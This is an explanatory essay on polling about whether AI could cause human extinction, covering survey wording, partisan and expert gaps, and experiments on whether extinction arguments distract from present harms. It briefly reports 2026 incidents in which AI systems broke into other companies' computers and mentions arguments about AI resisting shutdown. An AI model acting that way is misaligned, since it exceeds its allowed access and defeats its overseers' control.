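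Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 adults for the news site *Politico* in mid-September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. In late September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about human survival. An October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that 33% see a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

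In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, 44% of Americans polled by Monmouth University were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. In Britain, the polling company YouGov has asked people since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in the first year, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

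On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in the United States how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November. A survey at the end of 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, used the same wording. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with those from September 2026.

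| Date | Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Monmouth University | US adults | Worry that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| 2016 | YouGov | Britons | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | 5% chose robots or AI |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | US adults | As in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |
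| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 US adults | As in April | 43% |
| 2023 | YouGov | Britons | As in 2016 | Up 10 points |
| November–December 2024 | Reported by MarketingProfs | 1,110 US adults | As in April 2023 | 36% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | US liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
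| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for *Politico* | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| 9–13 October 2026 | Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | 2,545 US adults | Size of the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

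### Why the totals differ

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity would probably tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned. They might tell Public First that the risk was moderate or that it was very small, and they would be unlikely to tell Ipsos that it was high. The same belief could therefore place them in the 73%, and perhaps the 63%, but probably not the 33%.

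Public First's complete results suggest that this accounts for most of the difference. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the remaining answers: 15% thought the risk was very small, 7% thought there was none, and 15% did not know. So 37% chose one of the two most serious answers, 63% chose one of the top three, and 78% saw at least some risk. The 33% in the Ipsos poll is close to 37%, and Quinnipiac's 73% is between 63% and 78%. One would expect roughly these figures if the three firms had questioned the same public and many people who thought the risk was small were still concerned.

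The word "concerned" is ambiguous, because it can describe how likely people think something is or how terrible they think it would be. A parent can be very concerned about a house fire and still think one very unlikely. Quinnipiac also described the danger cautiously, asking about future systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can accept that without expecting anyone to die. YouGov asked about AI actually causing the end of the human race, so its 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 don't show a rise of 27 points.

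Questions about the size of a risk are less ambiguous, but nobody has defined "moderate". One person may use it for a 2% risk and another for 40%. "Realistic", the word YouGov used when it asked the British public *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), has the same problem. Questions can also be vague about dates. *Politico* asked about humanity being destroyed one day, which could be in 500 years. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities repeated and extended an earlier YouGov poll with 2,444 American adults, and asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50.

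Polls give much lower figures when people have to choose between dangers. Monmouth's American poll found 44% and YouGov's British poll 5%, only a year apart, and the two countries can hardly have differed that much. Monmouth's respondents could worry about AI as well as everything else, while YouGov's had only three choices. When YouGov put the same kind of question to 1,128 American citizens in August 2025, in a survey titled *Artificial Intelligence*, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, and anyone who chose all three could not also choose AI.

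Headlines about the *Politico* poll left out most of this. Landymore (2026) reported the figures correctly, but they don't support the article's title, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That majority includes the 26% who called the risk moderate, and few people who are terrified of something would describe it that way. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* presented people's estimates of the risk as fear.

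### How easily do people agree?

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey question suggests, a bias called acquiescence. It is a particular problem when respondents have never thought about the subject. Polls on extinction from AI may be prone to it, because they present an alarming idea and respondents have only a few seconds to say how alarmed they are.

In a YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figure was 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. One in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Given the figure for aliens, many people probably say "somewhat likely" when they mean that they can't rule something out.

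The comparison with aliens shows how readily people call an extinction threat somewhat likely. Subtracting the 25% for aliens from the 44% for AI would not give the share who genuinely believe AI is a threat, though, because some people may really expect aliens.

Another problem is that some people in online polls click through without reading. People who answered *Politico*'s question at random would have spread evenly over the five levels of risk. Only 7% of the sample chose "no risk", so random answers can have added at most about seven points to any one level. Since 17% chose "almost certain", at least 10% of the sample must have chosen it deliberately. Random answers also can't explain the 63%, because they would have put only 60% of those with an opinion in the top three levels, and the actual share was 74%.

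Wording sometimes has little effect. In 2023 YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no context, 61% when it gave the argument for a pause, and 60% when it gave the arguments on both sides. Respondents may have already held firm opinions, or they may have found the arguments unpersuasive.

The answers a poll offers can matter more than the wording of the question. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac's poll the same month offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing seem to want something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a YouGov poll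 of 2,051 adults taken days after *Politico*'s, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

*What does the public think about AI*, a review of American and British polling by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reached a similar conclusion about attitudes to AI in general. Whether people were more positive or negative varied between surveys, and many respondents held both positive and negative views.

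### What changed between 2015 and 2026

Two polls repeated the same question over several years, and both recorded a rise. Monmouth's figure rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. The British figure hardly moved for six years and then rose by ten points in 2023. Because British respondents could still choose only three answers, AI must have displaced something else on many people's lists, which makes this better evidence of a real change than a rise in general concern would be.

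YouGov's American question has been asked most often since then, and concern at first fell, from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November and 36% at the end of 2024. The last drop is too large to be sampling error, although earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. The decline fits the claim in the 2026 podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy that the public had moved on.

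Concern later recovered. In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, so the national figure must have been well above 36%, unless moderates were far less worried than either group.

Almost all of the long-term change in concern about AI ending humanity was among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Three years later, the share had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives.

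### Party, age and country

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 also found Democrats more worried, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In *Politico*'s, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The detailed results in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) show that most of this gap came from the "significant" category, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. In both groups, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. That could mean that extreme pessimism is unrelated to party, or that careless respondents make up a similar share of both groups.

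The parties are further apart on AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. In the Ipsos poll, the parties were 30 points apart on economic inequality, nearly twice the gap on extinction.

Commentators have nevertheless described the subject as non-partisan. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported little difference between the parties in the *Politico* results, and CBS News reported that views did not closely follow age or party. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, studied sixteen worries about AI and found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Demographic characteristics, including political alignment, explained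 only 8% of the variation. Even in the autumn of 2026, a majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The parties' averages have moved apart, but party is a poor guide to an individual's view.

The simplest explanation for the growing gap is that politicians took sides. Trump called the warnings a hoax, while leading Democrats asked for tighter control of AI. Voters often follow their party on subjects they know little about. Liberals have also turned against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Some of the rise in liberal concern about extinction may be part of a growing dislike of AI.

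Young Americans use AI but are also less fond of it than older Americans. In the Ipsos poll, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. That question was about AI as a whole, and CBS News's finding suggests that age would make less difference to answers about machines harming people.

Surveys give conflicting results on whether people who know AI well or use it often worry more about it. In YouGov's survey of nine threats, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. But Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, summarised in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear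 most* (2026), found that heavy users worried less. Chapman asked about several everyday harms, and heavy users could worry less about those while still being concerned about extinction. The group of heavy users has also changed, from enthusiasts in the first months of ChatGPT to a large part of the population.

Far less is known about other countries. Of the 251 studies of public attitudes that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% covered the United States, 9% the United Kingdom and 8% China, and only about one in ten compared several countries. Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries before ChatGPT's release. People in richer countries such as Australia, Canada and the United States mostly described AI as worrying or futuristic, while those in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more excited about it. Respondents were describing AI in general, so these results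 can't show where people fear extinction most.

Politics affects opinions of AI in the same direction in Britain as in America. Perez and Dutta (2025) analysed the British Social Attitudes survey and found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits of various uses of AI outweighed the drawbacks. They studied particular applications, so this too is little direct evidence of what people think about the risk of extinction.

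### Jobs, hackers and data centres

Asking people how large a risk is doesn't show how much they think about it. An open-ended question would show this best, but pollsters rarely ask one about AI. The next best measure is a list of fears, which shows where extinction ranks against other worries.

It ranks low. The Ipsos poll asked about five risks from the growth of AI, and the percentages who considered each one high were:

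- 73% for AI hacking into secure computer systems
- 65% for the loss of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for greater economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction

Extinction came last, 21 points below the next lowest. Still, a third of the population saw a high risk of it, which is a lot of people for such a severe outcome. About the same share, 34%, thought there was a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

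People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. CBS News found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but even more worried about misuse. The four-step argument is about machines that pursue a wrong objective, which is the danger the public finds less worrying. It is unclear how many people have that argument in mind when they tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity. Some may be imagining a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or a war between countries with AI weapons.

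Chapman's survey compares fears about AI with Americans' other fears. In the spring of 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. It was the first time that fears about AI had reached the top ten. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships were both in the top 25. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do year after year.

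Opinions about AI have most clearly affected politics over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. In the Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. A Czech report on the poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, describes AI and data centres as important issues in the 2026 races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from Trump's support for the buildings. The report says public fears mainly concern practical consequences.

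Talking Points Memo argued that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are separate, and the numbers support this. Even if everyone who sees a high risk of extinction also opposed new data centres, they would make up only half of the opponents. The other half must have different reasons, such as electricity bills, water use or the view from their homes.

Two thirds of voters may see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, but a candidate who talks about electricity prices is probably closer to what they care about. Staff at The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, discussed what might make voters care more about the dangers of AI. One of them worried that the answer was "a crisis". Another compared the subject to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly doing so would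 hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The staff also noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

There is little sign that fear of extinction changes how people behave. The frequent users in YouGov's survey were more worried than people who never used AI, but they kept using it. In the Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. People can hold these worries and still use AI without being hypocrites, because one person giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent extinction, just as one person selling a car does very little about climate change.

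### The public and the experts

Members of the public are more negative about AI than the people who study it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI considering humans a threat, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risks less weight, relative to benefits, when judging a scenario's overall value.

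Experts' greater knowledge may not fully explain why they fear AI less than the public does. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Experts have also chosen to work on AI, and people who dislike a technology seldom make a career of it.

The gap between the public and AI researchers on extinction itself may be fairly small. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, 51% put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, and at least three quarters put it at 1% or more. If a "moderate" risk starts somewhere between 1% and 10%, the share of researchers who see at least a moderate risk is between those two figures, as is the public's 63%.

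The two groups probably differ more at the extreme. People who are nearly sure that AI will kill everyone seem to be rarer among researchers than among the public. If 17% of the researchers had put the chance of disaster at 90% or more, they alone would have contributed at least 15 points to the average. The other worried researchers would have brought it to at least about 19%. The actual average was 18%, so the margin is thin.

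After the extinction statement of 2023, critics suspected AI companies of scaring people to advertise their products. In the *Politico* poll, 26% of Americans shared that suspicion, while about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Together, the results imply that roughly a quarter of Americans or more think these leaders are sincere about the danger but don't trust them. This combination is reasonable, since someone who sincerely believes that his product could kill everyone may still be untrustworthy because he keeps building it.

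### Did the news frighten people?

*Politico*'s poll began on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI down and a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning. Landymore presented the results in the context of these events and concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". That may be true, but nobody had asked the same question in August, so the poll can't show whether the 63% was an increase.

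Quinnipiac did ask twice, in March and September 2026, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The serious incidents at AI companies, the resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls, but the September result, 53% expecting more harm, had hardly changed. The summer's events did not make Americans noticeably gloomier about AI in general, though they could have increased fear of extinction, which the question did not measure. Chapman collected its answers in the spring, so fear of AI reached its top ten before the incidents.

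The 2023 polls are an even better check on the influence of headlines. YouGov polled in April, before the extinction statement of 30 May, and again in November, almost six months after it. If the front-page stories had caused a lasting rise in fear, the November figure should have been higher, but it was three points lower. Concern could have risen briefly in June and fallen again before November. It may also have been high already in April because of the letter calling for a pause. The polls can rule out a large, lasting effect from publicity about the statement, but they can't separate the effect of the letter from that of ChatGPT.

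The British increase in 2023 has the same problem. YouGov mentions both ChatGPT and the extinction statement as background, and both were new since its previous poll. Neither of that year's open letters can have caused the American increase in the Monmouth series, because Monmouth's second poll was in January 2023, before either letter was published. ChatGPT could have caused it, but so could warnings from Musk or Hawking, or anything else in the preceding eight years.

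The growing difference between liberals and conservatives is also evidence that coverage doesn't simply produce fear. From 2022 to 2024, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in a slightly larger share of their articles on AI harms than left-wing outlets did. Yet conservatives ended up no more worried than before, while liberals became much more worried. Politicians' comments on the warnings may have mattered more than how often newspapers printed them.

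Even if public concern rose sharply right after a news story, the cause would be somewhat uncertain. When an AI company admits that its system has broken into someone else's computers, people may be reacting to the incident itself or to the way journalists described it. Public concern can also increase coverage, because editors print more about a subject when they notice that it worries readers.

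The news also affects when pollsters ask about AI. Between 10 and 21 September 2026, Public First, CBS News and *The Economist* all polled Americans about AI, and YouGov polled the British public. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduces its results by referring to that week's warnings. Polls taken at such times probably measure public concern near its peak. The lowest figure in YouGov's American series, 36%, is from the end of 2024, when hardly anyone was writing about extinction.

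## Does hearing the arguments change minds or crowd out other worries?

Hearing the case for existential risk seems to raise people's estimates of the danger somewhat, particularly if they knew little about it. It doesn't seem to make them much less worried about biased software or lost jobs. Both conclusions rest on a handful of studies. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, and only about 31 used survey experiments. There is even weaker evidence on whether talk about extinction leads editors, foundations and governments to neglect other problems.

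### An hour with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of the book's two authors, summarised the argument in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand. For instance, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

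For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares invited the audience to fill in an anonymous survey before and after the event, and 89 people completed both. The main question was the general one from Katja Grace's surveys, about the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, but it added the assumption that nobody did much to impede the companies developing AI. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

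| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

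People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, which probably explains most of this pattern. But the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers ended the evening further from the experts' view. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the objections. That is possible, though only two of the ten changed their answers.

The two authors calculate that a tendency to move upwards makes the changes they saw 3,734 times as likely as they would be if up and down were equally likely. Random variation is therefore very unlikely to explain the shift. But the cause remains unclear, because there was no control group that heard, say, a lecture on another subject. After an hour of warnings, some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously.

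The size of the shift is also uncertain. The survey offered seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. A move from 59% to 61% therefore counts as a move from 50% to 70%, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction before Soares spoke. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Forty people at the lecture answered only the first survey, and if they skipped the second because the talk hadn't moved them, the average rise is too high. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when people shaken by the talk might have been more willing to say they had known little.

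Soares was trying to persuade the audience, and he and Kestin also measured whether he had succeeded. They acknowledge many of the study's limits, including the self-selected audience and the social pressure. The study is decent evidence that a practised speaker can shift the views of about a third of a sympathetic audience, but not that the shift lasts after they leave the room.

### Five headlines

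In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested much milder exposure to the arguments on many more people, with random assignment. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

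Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants of each experiment into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

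The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 of a point in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the scale in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

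That effect is small, but it came from only a minute or two of reading. The control group had also lived through 2023's open letters and front-page stories about AI risk, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines. A first encounter with the idea could well have a larger effect.

### What AI researchers made of the arguments

Field ran a similar test on AI experts, as part of the survey that found most of them unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random:

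- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", about the difficulty of alignment
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay of 2000, which is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a vivid scenario of the near future
- a *Wired* news article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

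The experts rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was statistically significant. The four passages had similar effects. The experts rated Russell's as the most plausible and convincing, but the differences in their reactions to the passages were not statistically significant either.

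Field took the lack of movement as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. The experiment was too small to support this, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. Before the reading, answers on whether the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on a five-point scale, which puts the margin of error on the difference between two passages at about 0.7 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to detect a change of 0.25, which Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of people to find. The experts could have reacted as strongly as the public did, and Field's experiment could have missed it.

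The baseline was also a little awkward, because an article about stopping the misuse of AI could itself make a reader more concerned.

The written comments are more revealing than the averages. One expert complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to drawing conclusions from a trend line, because by the same reasoning transistors would eventually shrink below the Planck length, a scale far smaller than any particle. These readers may have been defensive, but they gave reasons, and they wanted a kind of evidence that the passages did not offer.

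A long conversation may do more to change minds than a short text. Field had taken the nine statements from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all of the researchers had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments about wrong objectives and about resisting shutdown, and they were split on both. Those who rejected the shutdown argument mostly gave the same replies as Yann LeCun in 2019, that designers would not choose an objective that led a system to resist shutdown, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it.

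Five or six months later, 51% of the interviewed researchers said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are high figures for a single conversation. But a lasting effect could be a new worry or a firmer rejection of the arguments, and the researchers gave their answers to the person who had interviewed them, which may have influenced what they said.

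Gates and a colleague then asked 28 researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. According to Field's summary, machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material. The researchers rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, highest and a piece by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lowest.

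Steinhardt's posts say very little about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because there was less to disagree with. That weakens the case for advocates sending them to everyone. Gates asked how much people liked each text, agreed with it and learned from it, but these questions don't measure whether it changed their minds. The ratings also don't separate the effect of what a text says from the effect of who wrote it. Russell's passage may have done well in Field's experiment because of its arguments or because of his name, and researchers could test this by putting different names on the same text.

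### The charge of distraction

Some critics worry that warnings about existential risk may draw attention away from more urgent problems. Hoes and Gilardi trace this concern to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. It also came up in the expert interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), in which a humanities scholar said that stories about AGI were easy to tell, but that this did not make AGI the greatest risk.

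The complaint became much louder in 2023. On 31 March, just after the open letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply through Gebru's research organisation, the DAIR Institute (2023). They were known for "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In the reply, they called it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They listed harms already happening, including worker exploitation, data theft, floods of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules forcing companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and the moderators traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

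Gebru and her co-authors were a little unfair to say that the pause letter addressed none of the harms on their list, because the letter raised concerns about propaganda and proposed watermarking synthetic media, which they endorsed. They argued more convincingly that people who talk about what powerful digital minds might do treat the machine as responsible, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". A company whose software wrongly turns down loan applicants would presumably rather people discussed rogue superintelligence than the company's own decisions.

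After Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, also urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. In June a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. It said that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Alex Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that doomers were relying on "junk science", meaning company papers about GPT-4 that outsiders could not check because OpenAI would not describe its training data. Ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blamed reporters for inviting predictions of disaster.

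Few of the critics explained how the distraction was supposed to happen. The clearest account was by Blake Richards and three colleagues in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so everyone ends up focusing on the same thing. This is plausible, but it leaves open which topics would lose attention. A front-page story on extinction could displace one on biased hiring software or one on a royal wedding. It could also get readers interested in other problems with AI, including biased hiring software.

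The charge that extinction talk serves the industry isn't straightforward either. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned like the critics that speculation about the future should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta gave away its models for others to build on, so it had reason to prefer a debate about deepfakes to one about whether anybody should be allowed to release such models.

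### Two kinds of reply

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to the *Nature* editorial on grounds of risk management. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers had warned against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them.

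Price thought the safety standard for a technology that might kill eight billion people should be at least as strict as the one for commercial aviation, which he put at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% or 10% is at least 500,000 times higher than that accident rate. Price admits that the comparison is very crude, since airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, while humanity may create superintelligence only once. But the gap is so large that the exact standard hardly matters. Even if the researchers' estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk would still be at least 500 times the aviation standard.

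Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk because it is unlikely, but a weaker answer to the charge that the risk distracts from other problems, because a risk can be worth taking seriously and still get too much attention. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that if the signatories really believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. Price's rule can help people decide when to start worrying, but not how to divide a budget between a catastrophe that is possible and an injustice that is certain.

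The other common reply is that people can worry about both. Brauner and Chan argued this in *Time* (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023), and Price agreed, adding that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk and that early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. The incidents of 2026 make the two kinds harder to separate, because an AI system that breaks into a company's computers does present harm and also shows the sort of behaviour that people worried about losing control had predicted.

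### Did the headlines distract anyone?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments partly to test whether people worry about both existential risk and immediate harms. If the critics were right about individuals, people who had just read about existential risk should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how their ratings differed. The adjusted p-value is, roughly, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The researchers needed this correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck alone.

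| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
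| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the critics predicted. The seventh is in the direction they predicted, and its p-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. That result alone would not support the article's title.

The third experiment is the best reason not to make too much of the 0.42 fall in the second. Its result for impact has a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 in that experiment is very unlikely. But the two experiments differed in ways that could matter. In the second, half of the participants were British, and each person rated a single immediate harm instead of all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, which is more careful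 than their title and describes the table better. Hoes was similarly careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. The question asked how significant each outcome would be *if it happened*, so a threat to humanity's existence should score far higher than biased software. Perhaps people gave nearly everything a high score, or perhaps they were expressing general unease about AI rather than weighing one outcome against another. In either case, the ratings can't detect small shifts in priorities well.

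Gebru and her colleagues had made a different complaint, that apocalyptic language exaggerates what AI systems can do. The one clear effect on immediate harms, the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment, gives this some support. People who read the apocalyptic headlines thought AI more capable of causing both kinds of harm, although the effect on immediate harms was smaller in the third experiment.

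### Newsrooms, foundations and governments

Someone filling in a rating scale can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but an editor has only one lead story and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings. An editor could care about bias as much as before and still drop the article on it because Stephen Hawking or Elon Musk had just said something frightening. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could therefore all have kept their worries even if newspapers had replaced stories about bias with stories about extinction. The researchers did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but their published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings.

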